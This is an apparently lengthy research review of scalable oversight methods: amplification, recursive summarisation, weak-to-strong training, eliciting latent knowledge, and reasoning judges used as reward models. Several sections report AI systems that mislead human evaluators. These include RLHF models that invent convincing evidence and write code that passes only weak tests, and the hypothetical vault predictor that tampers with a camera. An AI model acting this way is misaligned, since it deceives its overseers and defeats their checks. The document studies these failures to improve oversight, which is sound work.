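H′ reduces the human effort needed. If each query took a person two minutes, 24,000 queries would take 800 hours, while people could not write out tens of millions of answers. H′ can learn from so few examples because splitting a question is simpler than answering it, and because the rules in these puzzles were very simple. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more data.

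Computation per question roughly doubled. The system called X and H′ three to ten times to produce each training answer, then trained on that answer about ten times. X also processed each puzzle's facts once and reused the result for many questions, which made training about ten times faster.

X was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions of one depth than X was on questions one level simpler, because each of its answers depended on several of X's simpler answers being right. Errors therefore accumulated, but not enough to stop X from learning. The splitting algorithm caught some of them by returning a question mark when sub-answers contradicted each other and, on the shortest-path puzzle, by checking that the proposed next point was next to the starting point. A person who splits questions about transit policy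 has few checks that are this easy to run.

Christiano and colleagues said the experiment gave no evidence on whether people can break interesting real tasks into parts, or whether a model could learn to imitate the messy way people do it. OpenAI planned to use people in later work. Ought's data project was meant to prepare for the same kind of distillation.

### Summarising books from summaries of parts

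An OpenAI team that included Christiano tried a version of the method with people in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021). They trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels. A fixed rule cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and so on up to a single summary of the book. For each step, people wrote a summary or chose the better of two, seeing only the text given to the model.

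This saved a lot of human time. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours and writing a summary took another hour, over 50 times as long as one of the small steps. In the time people took to make about 100,000 small judgments, they could have read and summarized at most 2,000 books.

The team then tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, which two people had read in full. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and so did some human-written ones. But on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and the scores for whole books were well below those for any of the individual steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors adding up from level to level.

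The quality of the human labels also depended on the model. People agreed less about which summary was better when the lower-level summaries they worked from were incoherent. An unreliable model therefore makes the amplified judgments unreliable, and a predictor trained too early at the upper levels learns from noisy labels.

Wu and colleagues did not distill their system into one model that goes straight from book to summary. Such a model would have had to read a whole book at once, and most of the computation was in the first level anyway. Keeping the levels separate also lets a reader trace a suspicious claim in the final summary back to the passage it came from, which is harder with a distilled model because it gives only the final summary.

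### How errors add up

Suppose an answer needs ten sub-answers, each right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the answer is right with probability

0.98¹⁰ = 0.82

Now add a second layer, so that each of the ten sub-answers needs ten of its own. Combining them correctly also works 98% of the time. That makes 100 small answers and ten combinations, and

0.98¹¹⁰ = 0.11

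So a model that is right 98% of the time produces a wrong answer about nine times in ten after two layers.

The calculation assumes that one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong, which is true of a shuffle but not of every judgment. Someone who weighs ten considerations about a transit plan may reach the same verdict even if one of them is wrong. If no single error changes the verdict, one layer is right 98% of the time instead of 82%.

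Where every part matters, the usual remedy is redundancy, which Christiano has called reliability amplification. The person puts each sub-question to three copies of the model and takes the majority answer, which is right with probability

0.98³ + 3 × 0.98² × 0.02 = 0.9988

Ten such answers are all correct about 99% of the time. This works because two copies are unlikely to make a mistake on the same question if their mistakes are independent. But if the model has misunderstood something, all three copies may be wrong. The table shows how much this matters.

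| How each small answer is produced | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 82% | 11% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 99% | 88% |
| Majority of three, half of the errors shared by all copies | 90% | 32% |
| Majority of three, all errors shared | 82% | 11% |

A majority vote of five restores 99% accuracy even for two layers if the copies' errors are independent, but more votes don't help if the copies share the same errors. On questions where the model is usually wrong, voting makes things worse. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

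The strongest evidence for redundancy comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used a small OpenAI model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and just over a million moves. A separate call to the model made each move, seeing only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p and the lead required is k, the chosen answer is right with probability at least

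1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.98 and k = 3, the expected error rate is about one in 118,000 steps. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step. The system made no errors in the million moves.

Meyerson and colleagues tried to keep errors independent by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these often came from faulty reasoning. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two answers were both wrong, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

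The method did much worse on a puzzle with harder steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, where two blocks of pieces swap places. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time and tended to make the same mistake. With 11 pieces a side, voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76%. With 12 a side, voting raised it only from 0% to 16%. Letting the model plan several moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed raised the success rate to 100% with 11 pieces a side and 56% with 12. The system would still accept a wrong move if every copy of the model chose it, since it looks ahead only when the answers disagree.

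Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggle with largely different moves, so a vote among several models might help. But Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that the errors of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini correlated at 0.60 on questions relevant to AI oversight, compared with 0.41 for a model and a panel of three people. People's errors are more independent of a model's, which is a reason to keep people involved.

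But people lose some of that independence when a model does part of the work. In the same study, Gemini split each task into sub-tasks, filled in the answers it was confident of and left the rest to the human rater. Panels working this way were right 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for panels working alone. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, however, the assisted panels were right only 21.8% of the time, compared with 36.2% for panels working alone. On one of the eight datasets, Gemini had filled in 96% of the sub-answers, so the raters were mostly reviewing its work. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions don't prove cause. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the person at the top of the tree will catch the model's mistakes.

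### Questions unlike the training questions

Every figure in the table depends on the 98% accuracy, which a team would measure on questions like those in training. But each round of amplification involves harder questions than the last. If accuracy on the new sub-questions falls to 90%, an answer that needs ten of them to be right will be correct only 35% of the time.

People who expect distillation errors to stay small can point to the 2018 puzzles, where X stayed close to its target through several levels. They can also argue that training can continue as long as the target is even slightly better than X, and that each round's fresh answers give the person another chance to correct old mistakes. Those who expect the errors to grow reply that a hidden mistake in an early model gets into every later answer that depends on it. X can also reach the combined answer by a different route from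 the person's. Christiano and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because solving a problem whole can be far more efficient than solving it in pieces. But X may also follow a shortcut that matches the person's answers on familiar questions and fails on others.

The 2018 experiment provides little evidence about this, because the team chose the training questions so that every sub-question was reasonably likely to appear among them. Christiano and colleagues noted that in a realistic setting the designer would have to ensure this overlap. This is hard because people ask whatever sub-questions seem useful, and these change as X improves, which is also why the team had to keep retraining H′ throughout.

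The book summaries give evidence for both views. After each round of training, the model wrote different summaries, so the next level up received text unlike anything in its training. Wu and colleagues did not measure how much harm this did. A model trained only on the opening section of each book, with one level of combining, summarised whole books about as well as a model trained on every level, which is good evidence that skill at summarising carries over. But training at the higher levels brought no improvement, and the last model trained that way was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation for this and could not rule out a bug.

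*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes what must hold when developers train on an easier substitute for the real task. Good performance on the substitute must indicate good performance on the real task, this must still be true in deployment, and the performance itself must carry over. In amplification, the substitute is matching the combined answer. A team can easily check whether X still matches it on new questions, since H′ can produce as many combined answers as needed. Checking whether the combined answer is what the overseer would conclude after long thought requires an audit sample of real deliberations, which are possible only for questions a person can still handle alone.

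### Which judgments can be split

Christiano and colleagues thought that most complex tasks could be split well enough. The copies don't have to be efficient, because X can still learn from the result if ten of them together do only slightly better than one. They can work one after another, and they have no careers or rivalries to manage. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite these problems. For a choice between two transit designs, a person could ask about cost, usefulness and risks, split each question further, and then decide how much each should count. The person's values enter mostly at that last stage, and X is supposed to learn them along with the facts.

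Some judgments depend on information that no single part of the material contains. The model saw only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a character is asked for her hand, and it reported a marriage proposal, but the chapter makes clear that she was being asked to dance. More context would fix that mistake. Wu and colleagues describe a harder case, in which small details scattered through a novel build up a theme such as love or resentment. Each detail is too minor to appear in a chapter summary, so the theme is missing when the summaries are combined. A panel's sense that a colleague has become untrustworthy could be lost in the same way.

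Splitting a task into very small parts can also cause trouble. On Checkers Jumping, a model that saw only one move at a time could not detect that an earlier move was wrong. The best results came from parts small enough to keep the model focused but long enough for a mistake to show up. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, whereas a person facing a hard judgment has to work out both.

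Recent papers differ on who should split a task into parts. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that splitting by people is hard to scale to complex tasks, and proposes training a stronger model to split them into parts that a human-level model can judge. This gives the model control over which questions anyone asks. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the system breaks a task into a tree of small choices, and the user picks or ranks options at each one. The system passes these preferences on to later choices, so the user never needs to understand the whole task.

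Splitting a question into parts sometimes helps people only as much as letting the model answer it would. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people correctly answered 37.5% of questions about long stories on their own and 62.5% when an AI system split the questions into parts. The AI answered nearly all of those parts itself, and it also scored 62.5% working alone.

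*Automated alignment is harder than you think* concludes that it is unclear whether amplification or related methods work for research tasks without clear success criteria. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks that are hard to split. It divides the supervision, rather than the task, among experts in different fields, who give weaker labels that only rule out wrong answers.

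## When a model learns the fast judgment instead of the slow one

Distillation trains a model to match slow answers, but it can match most of them without learning anything that deliberation adds. Suppose a team has 1,000 yes-or-no cases, each with a fast and a slow judgment, and the two agree in 850. A model trained mostly on fast judgments gets all 850 right, plus 50 of the other 150. It scores 90% overall, but only 33% on the cases where deliberation changed the answer.

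A very different model could have the same overall score.

| | Right where fast and slow agree (of 850) | Right where they disagree (of 150) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the fast judgment | 850 | 0 | 85% |
| Mostly copies it | 850 | 50 | 90% |
| Has learned roughly what the panel looks for | 765 | 135 | 90% |

The last two models both make 100 mistakes. The one that mostly copies the fast judgment makes all of its mistakes where that judgment is also wrong, so a person who checks its answers quickly will miss every mistake. The other makes 85 of its mistakes on cases that people get right in seconds, so a quick check would catch those. Anyone who monitors the models this way will prefer the one that mostly copies.

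### Testing on the disagreement cases

A team can tell these models apart by collecting verdicts on disagreement cases and reporting accuracy on them separately. But it doesn't know which cases these are until a panel has deliberated. If 15% of cases are disagreement cases, a team that spends 1,000 hours collecting verdicts on 200 randomly drawn cases will find about 30. A score of 33% on 30 cases has a margin of error of about 17 points.

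Sending the panel only the cases where the model disagrees with the fast judgment would be cheaper, but it would make the copier look perfect. In the example, the copier disagrees with the fast judgment 50 times and is right every time. All 100 of its failures are among the 950 cases where it agrees.

A better method is to deliberate more often on cases where quick raters split or say they are unsure. Suppose such cases make up 200 of the 1,000 and include 90 of the 150 disagreement cases. Then 100 verdicts on these and 100 on the remaining 800 would turn up about 52 disagreement cases, instead of the 30 expected from 200 cases chosen at random. Because this over-represents the first group, the team has to weight the accuracy in each group by the group's share of all disagreement cases, here 60% and 40%. Only seven or eight of the 52 would come from the second group, in which the quick raters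 were united, confident and wrong. A model trained on their judgments is least likely to get these cases right, and the test has the least data on them.

Noise in the verdicts also affects this score more than it affects overall accuracy. Suppose deliberation really changes the answer in 110 of 1,000 cases, and the panel errs at random in 5% of all cases. The errors hide five or six of the real changes and create about 44 false ones among the other 890 cases, so the team sees about 149 disagreement cases. A predictor that always gave the panel's usual answer would match about 104 of them, or 70%, although its overall accuracy would be 95%. A team that expected 100% would wrongly conclude that the predictor had learned too much from the fast judgments.

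### Many cheap labels or a few costly ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked how a team with a fixed budget should divide it between cheap and costly labels. The costly labels were the correct answers that came with standard datasets. The cheap ones came from a small language model, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5, rather than from people answering quickly. They trained this model on 8,000 correct answers, then had it label those cases and up to 50,500 others.

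They priced a costly label at $1 in an invented currency and a cheap one at 10 cents, and also tried other prices for cheap labels. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, first on the cheap labels until its results on held-back examples stopped improving, and then on the costly labels for a separate set of cases. The held-back examples counted towards the budget. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of seven language benchmarks covering reading comprehension, grammar, science questions and common sense about social situations.

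The table gives the best average accuracy on three of these tasks at each budget. In the last column, the prompt also contained two example questions with cheap labels.

| Budget | Share of labels that were cheap in the best mix | Accuracy | Accuracy with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
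| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

Mallen and Belrose describe three budget ranges. With very little money, a team should buy only cheap labels, because it can't afford enough of either kind to finish training the model. With a lot, it should buy only costly ones. In between, at roughly $256 to $512, a mix beats either kind alone. The team can buy enough cheap labels for the model to learn all it can from them, and the remaining money is better spent on correct answers. In the best mix at $257, 90% of the labels are cheap, but they take only about half the money. At $1,025, they take about 4%.

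A simple calculation shows why the best choice changes with the budget. Suppose a team wants to know what share of a website's lectures is worth recommending, and the true share is near half. Fast judgments put it ten percentage points too high, verdicts have no bias, and a verdict costs as much as ten fast judgments. If the team can afford B verdicts, the expected squared error is about

0.25/B from verdicts alone, and 0.1² + 0.25/(10B) from fast judgments alone.

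The fast judgments have a lower error when B = 10 (0.0125 against 0.025), but the verdicts have a lower error when B = 50 (0.005 against 0.0105). Collecting more fast judgments shrinks the second term but doesn't change the squared bias of 0.1².

When the cheap labels were better, they did nearly as well alone, so mixing them with costly ones helped over a narrower range of budgets. Larger models needed fewer costly labels. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, even 1,024 correct answers did not reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew, whereas 256 brought out most of what a 70-billion version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepted, so Mallen and Belrose could not find a budget at which cheap labels helped that model. They caution that differences between the service and their own training may explain part of this.

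They also tried spending the expensive labels on the cases where the model was least sure after the first stage. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a $257 budget, which may be due to chance, and made no difference at the other budgets. If a model has copied a confident mistake from fast human judgments, it won't be unsure about that case, so the method won't select it.

If a five-hour verdict counts as $1, a team with 1,000 hours has a budget of $200, close to where mixing began to help the 8-billion-parameter model. But the experiment favours cheap labels in two ways. Making them took 8,000 correct answers, which a team with 200 verdicts doesn't have. And the small model's errors came from limited ability, whereas hurried people often use a different standard, such as whether a lecturer sounds authoritative, which produces a pattern of errors that a stronger model can learn. Mallen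 and Belrose say it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble work that challenges human experts, and their main results are overall accuracies, which don't separate out the cases that the cheap labels got wrong.

### Weak teachers and strong students

The experiment builds on a 2023 result. Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones and found that the "student" often became more accurate than its "teacher", which they called *weak-to-strong generalization*. The usual explanation is that the strong model already has a good representation of the task from its earlier training on text, so it learns the correct answers more easily than the teacher's mistakes. In support of this, students were more accurate if they had first trained on unlabelled material related to the task. But they did not match models trained on correct labels, and they copied some of their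 teachers' errors.

Robinson, Jegelka and Sra had already studied using many poor labels to speed up learning from a few good ones in *Strength from Weakness* (2020). Their method learns features from the poor labels, then uses those features to learn from the good ones. With n good labels alone, the excess error typically falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many. With enough poor labels, it can fall almost as fast as 1/n, so halving it takes about twice as many good labels. The number of poor labels needed grows with n² if they are categories and with n⁴ if they are continuous numbers. For 200 good labels, n² is 40,000 and n⁴ is 1.6 billion. The theory ignores constant factors, so these numbers show only how steeply the requirement grows. Still, the result suggests that collecting fast judgments as exact probabilities could require far more of them than collecting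 them as categories.

The result also requires that the features that predict the poor labels help predict the good ones. This is plausible where the two labels agree but may fail where they disagree, since a model can predict a viewer's thirty-second impression of a lecture from the lecturer's manner without ever learning to check a source.

Training on a blend of the two kinds of label doesn't remove the problem. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) concludes that when two sources of labels are both biased, training on a mixture of them generally can't produce a model that converges on the right answer, however much data there is. The paper proposes a procedure with better theoretical properties but calls it impractical.

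More recent methods try to separate good weak labels from bad ones. *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) lists several, including combining teachers, having them debate, and giving them less influence when the student is confident in its own answer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to estimate whether the strong model can already answer a question correctly. If so, the model keeps its own answer; otherwise, it learns from weak labels smoothed across similar cases. On the three tasks the paper reports, the weak model was right 79–84% of the time and a strong model trained on correct answers was right 90–93% of the time, which leaves a gap of about ten points for these methods to close.

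Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, came close to closing that gap. They used a set of correct labels to train a small network that estimates whether a given weak label is right. The network reads the weak teacher's internal activations, because these often contain better evidence of a mistake than the confidence the teacher expresses. The team then kept only the weak labels with the highest scores and trained the student on them. They measured how much of the possible gain this recovered:

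recovery = (accuracy with the method − accuracy without training) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy without training)

For general-knowledge questions, the teacher model had 0.6 or 1 billion parameters and was right about half the time or less. The results for two of the students follow.

| | OLMo2, 13 billion parameters | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the task | 73.8% | 79.4% |
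| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Weak labels the filter trusted | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

The filter recovered 96% of the possible gain for the first student and 101% for the second. Across eight students, its results were statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels for five, better for one and worse for two. On mathematics problems, it recovered 89–93%. It also worked when the correct labels came from a different benchmark with the same answer format, but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

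A team could use its verdicts in the same way, to learn when to trust a fast judgment, but because people have no activations to read, the filter would have to use things like stated confidence or time taken. A filter that works well passes only cases in which the fast judgment matches the verdict. The labels in the training set are then all correct, but a model can fit them perfectly by copying the fast judgment. The experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoided this problem because its students were larger models that already knew much of the material, so they did well on the other cases too. Whether a model will do as well on judgments it has not already absorbed from text is an open question.

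### What the model knows and what the evaluator would believe

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report information it has when people can't check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if a given plan is carried out. People rate the forecast videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos would look just as good. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, since it correctly forecasts what the camera will show.

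The obvious solution is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on simple situations in which they are sure of the answer, and hope it stays honest in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The *direct translator* finds the relevant part of the predictor's internal state and puts it into words.
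- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

Training uses cases where people know what happened, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and have the same training loss. Nothing in the data favours the direct translator. If people make even one mistake, the data favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake and the direct translator is penalised for being right. The two reporters differ only when people are fooled, which is when an honest answer is needed.

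A model that has learned the fast judgment is a human simulator that predicts what a hurried person would conclude. Cases where the fast and slow judgments disagree expose this, because a panel with more time can find what the hurried person missed. But a model that perfectly predicts the panel's verdicts is also a human simulator, only of more careful people. Where the panel itself would be fooled, this test can't detect the error because there is no slower human judgment to compare with.

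Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, an engineer labels code as correct or faulty, and a model learns to predict correctness. If every training label is right, predicting the truth and predicting the engineer's opinion earn the same reward. The two policies differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to see. The theorems concern ideal agents, which choose the best possible answers however their environment changes.

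1. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that can be learned, every such agent ends up simulating the evaluator.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator, unless the training method has some way of preferring the honest agent beyond how it behaves in training.

The second theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't establish how often real training would go wrong, which is what researchers mostly disagree about. Weak-to-strong results are the main evidence for optimism. Real students fall short of the ideal agents in the first theorem, and they avoid some of their teachers' learnable mistakes, apparently because the truth is the simpler pattern for them. But language models are trained on an enormous amount of human opinion, so what a person would say may also be a simple pattern for them. The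 teachers in most of these experiments were also small models whose errors were unlike people's. The theorems also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables. Christiano and colleagues think large models may do some of their thinking in terms that people don't share, and they tentatively consider translating between the two descriptions one of the key difficulties.

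### Attempts to separate the two

Better training data is one possible remedy. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a person should plan the tampering and then label what happened. The planner knows about the trick, which someone who only watches the video will probably miss. The same method would give a team cases where fast and slow judgments disagree, with little work. For example, a historian could plant five errors in a sound lecture. The team would know that the lecture contains errors without spending five hours checking it, while most quick viewers would notice nothing.

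Christiano and colleagues found that this could fail if the reporter learned to simulate a very thorough observer, who checks for every trick that a person could have thought of. The reporter would then do well in training but still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody understands. This matters much less to a team trying to predict a panel's verdict, because a very thorough observer is close to what that team wants. Planted errors could still mislead the team if real errors look different.

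A second group of proposals penalises the human simulator for how it works. One idea is to penalise long computations, since the simulator has to reconstruct everything a person would infer, while the translator only has to look up a fact. But if the predictor's model of the world is large enough, finding the fact could take longer than simulating the person. Christiano and colleagues still left this open as a promising direction. Another idea is to compare answers across similar situations. If two plans are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one of the videos, a reporter that mentions it only there is probably simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues worry that a reporter could learn to make its answers consistent while still simulating a person.

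The Alignment Research Center, which published the work of Christiano and colleagues, offered prizes for further proposals. Its *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator's answers depend only on what the camera shows. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

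A third approach uses a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to find a pattern in the model's activations that indicates the truth even when the model's answer is false. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023), by Mallen, Belrose and colleagues, develops this approach. Friedl and colleagues' second theorem does not rule out such methods, because they use information beyond the model's behaviour. The filter in *Trust Functions* is a related method.

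Harris, Corra and colleagues instead tell the model how good each judgment was. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), every training prompt describes the evaluator who gave the feedback. When the model is used, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any it met in training, so the model has to extrapolate. Ought's algorithms similarly treated the same person after 15 seconds and after four minutes as different people, but they only filled in judgments of a kind they had already seen.

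In the first experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters learned to write about politics from responses that all leaned progressive or conservative. Each training prompt named the slant of its response, and the test prompts named "unbiased" instead. An automated grader rated 64.8% of the model's response pairs even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without these descriptions and 49.4% for one trained with descriptions in random order, so the extra words alone did not help. The model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the descriptions recovered a little under half of the drop caused by the biased responses.

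The second experiment rewarded a model for agreeing with users about simple sums, even when the users were wrong. Each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and the final test described one who could not be swayed at all. On average, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% without the descriptions, but the method failed in three of the nine training runs. A team that relied on a single run would need some deliberate verdicts to find out whether the method had worked.

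The equivalent for slow judgments would be to state in each training prompt how long the person had, and then to ask the model what a person would answer after five hours. In both experiments, the model already had a fair idea of what an unbiased or strict evaluator would say, but it may have a poor idea of what a person would find in five hours with a lecturer's sources. Harris and colleagues present the experiments as a first demonstration and have not compared the method with its closest alternatives.

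### Evaluators with three minutes

In all of these cases, the fast judgments stay the same while a model learns from them. When developers train a model to win people's approval, its answers change in response, and the number of cases where fast and slow judgments disagree can grow. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score highly on a reward derived from people's ratings.

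In one task, the models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers. The correct answers came from three to five people with unlimited time, so they are slow judgments. In the other task, the models wrote short programs, which the researchers checked with an average of 34 tests each. The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and ten programming students to judge output the models produced before and after training, allowing three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program.

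Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The readers also judged less accurately. Among answers that were wrong both before and after training, the share they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the question task, and from 47% to 70% in another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. In the first version of the question task, the readers' overall error rate rose from 43% to 59%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

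The trained models invented more convincing evidence and made fewer of the contradictions that had revealed wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and passed the few tests that evaluators typically wrote. Evaluators used all of their three minutes on the answers and spent slightly more time on the programs than before, so they had not become lazier.

The short time limit is only part of the explanation, because the rewards in training did not come from these evaluators. One version of the question task used a reward learned from users' preferences between chatbots. The other used a reward learned from people who had judged similar arguments without any time limit, and the readers' error rate rose more in that version. So a team can't assume that a reward learned from unhurried people is safe. For programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which the researchers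 chose to imitate how the students checked code. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the faults in the reward were the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The study covers only two tasks and models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. It did not vary the time limit, so it doesn't show how much longer evaluators would have needed. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected faulty programs from a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on the models in this study, so probes that work on one model may fail on another.

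Developers often check a new model by looking at a few of its answers, and Wen and colleagues point out that this makes them hurried evaluators too. A disagreement rate measured before training also goes out of date, because training changes the answers that people judge. In the first version of the question task, readers made 43 mistakes in every 100 judgments before training and 59 after.

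## Language models that simulate an overseer's deliberation as a reward signal

The models in Wen and colleagues' study learned to win approval without becoming more accurate, because their reward did not measure careful judgment. One response is to base the reward on a prediction of the overseer's careful judgment. A direct predictor reads a case and outputs the verdict it expects. Alternatively, a language model can simulate the overseer's deliberation by writing out the considerations the overseer might weigh and then reaching a conclusion, which developers use as the reward signal for another model. Developers hope that written reasoning will work better on unfamiliar cases than a pattern learned from old verdicts, and that people can read it and find the mistakes.

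Researchers call the deliberating model the *judge* and the model in training the *policy*. The training loop has six steps.

1. The overseer deliberates on a small set of cases, for example by choosing the better of two answers to each question.
2. The team trains the judge to write out its reasoning and then give a verdict, and rewards it when the verdict matches the overseer's.
3. The policy writes two or more answers to each of many new questions.
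4. The judge reasons about these answers, perhaps several times, and the team combines its verdicts.
5. The team adjusts the policy so that it becomes more likely to give the answers the judge preferred.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, and from time to time the overseer deliberates on a random sample of the policy's current answers.

In step 2, the reward depends only on the final verdict, so the judge can get the reward with reasoning that the overseer would reject. A readable argument therefore doesn't prove that the judge weighs things as the overseer does.

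### Judges that write before they score

Developers trained earlier reward models on people's choices between two answers, and these models output only a number, with no explanation. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model gave feedback on answers using a list of principles written by people, and developers trained a reward model on this feedback.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University had the judge write its own principles for each question. They first tested whether principles help. GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers four times for each question, and the team kept only the principles that had led to the right choice. With these, Google's Gemma-2-27B picked the better answer to hard chat questions 68.0% of the time, compared with 59.1% without principles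 and 64.0% with its own. On questions about following instructions, its own principles didn't help. The selected principles had an unfair advantage, because the team had used the right answers to choose them.

The team trained the judge in two stages. First, they sampled several critiques of each case from a model, discarded critiques that picked the wrong answer, and dropped cases as too easy if every critique got them right. They then fine-tuned the judge on the remaining critiques. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the judge wrote principles, a critique and a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. It received a reward of +1 if the best answer got the highest score and −1 otherwise.

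In some cases the model rarely reached the right choice, so the team put that choice in the prompt and asked for a critique. The model sometimes took shortcuts in these critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. A judge that is given the overseer's verdict and asked for the deliberation behind it may likewise work backwards from the verdict to a justification.

A model that outputs only a score nearly always gives the same answer the same number, so asking it again adds little. The DeepSeek judge writes different principles each time, and its scores vary. The team added up the scores from several critiques, which also separates answers more finely than a single score out of ten. They then trained a score-only model, also based on Gemma-2-27B, to recognise bad critiques, and counted only the better half. The table shows average accuracy on the benchmarks.

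| Judge, based on Gemma-2-27B | One critique | 8 critiques | 32 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language-model judge | 67.0% | 67.6% | – |
| Critique followed by a bare score | 68.5% | 68.8% | – |
| DeepSeek judge | 67.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek judge, bad critiques filtered out | – | 72.0% | 72.8% |

GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 71.3%. The first column of the table uses randomly sampled critiques. When the DeepSeek judge instead always chose its most likely next word, a single critique scored 69.9%, only about one point below 32 unfiltered critiques.

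Eight DeepSeek critiques reached 70.6%, whereas a majority of nine judges that are each right 68% of the time would be right about 87% of the time if their errors were independent. Most of the errors must therefore recur from one critique to the next, or come from labels that no judge could have predicted. Sampling several critiques removes the judge's inconsistency, as Goldberg's equations did for clinicians, but it leaves mistakes that the judge makes every time. A team could still send the overseer the cases on which the critiques split.

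Judges that wrote out their reasoning did not always beat models that gave only a score. On questions with checkable answers, a score-only model trained from the same base was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 59.8% for one DeepSeek critique and 63.2% for 32 filtered ones. On another benchmark, RMB, the score-only model reached 57.9% and the DeepSeek judge 69.0%. Longer reasoning alone did not help either. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, did worse on 300 test cases than a smaller model that had been through only the first training stage.

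All these figures come from fixed sets of answers. Liu and colleagues left it to future work to use the judges as the reward in training.

### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

A slow judgment is sometimes better than a fast one because the person has learned how things turned out. A shopper who rates an assistant at the end of a chat has to guess whether the television it recommended will suit them, and the assistant can influence that guess. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), evaluators rate the advice after learning its consequences. Real consequences take time and can harm people, so a language model simulates them.

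The method requires this *world model* to predict what happens after the user's choice without access to the conversation. The assistant's claims can therefore change what the user chooses, but not the outcome it predicts for that choice. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to raise false hopes, even if the world model contains errors. But if the world model overrates some kind of product, the assistant can still earn reward by steering users towards it.

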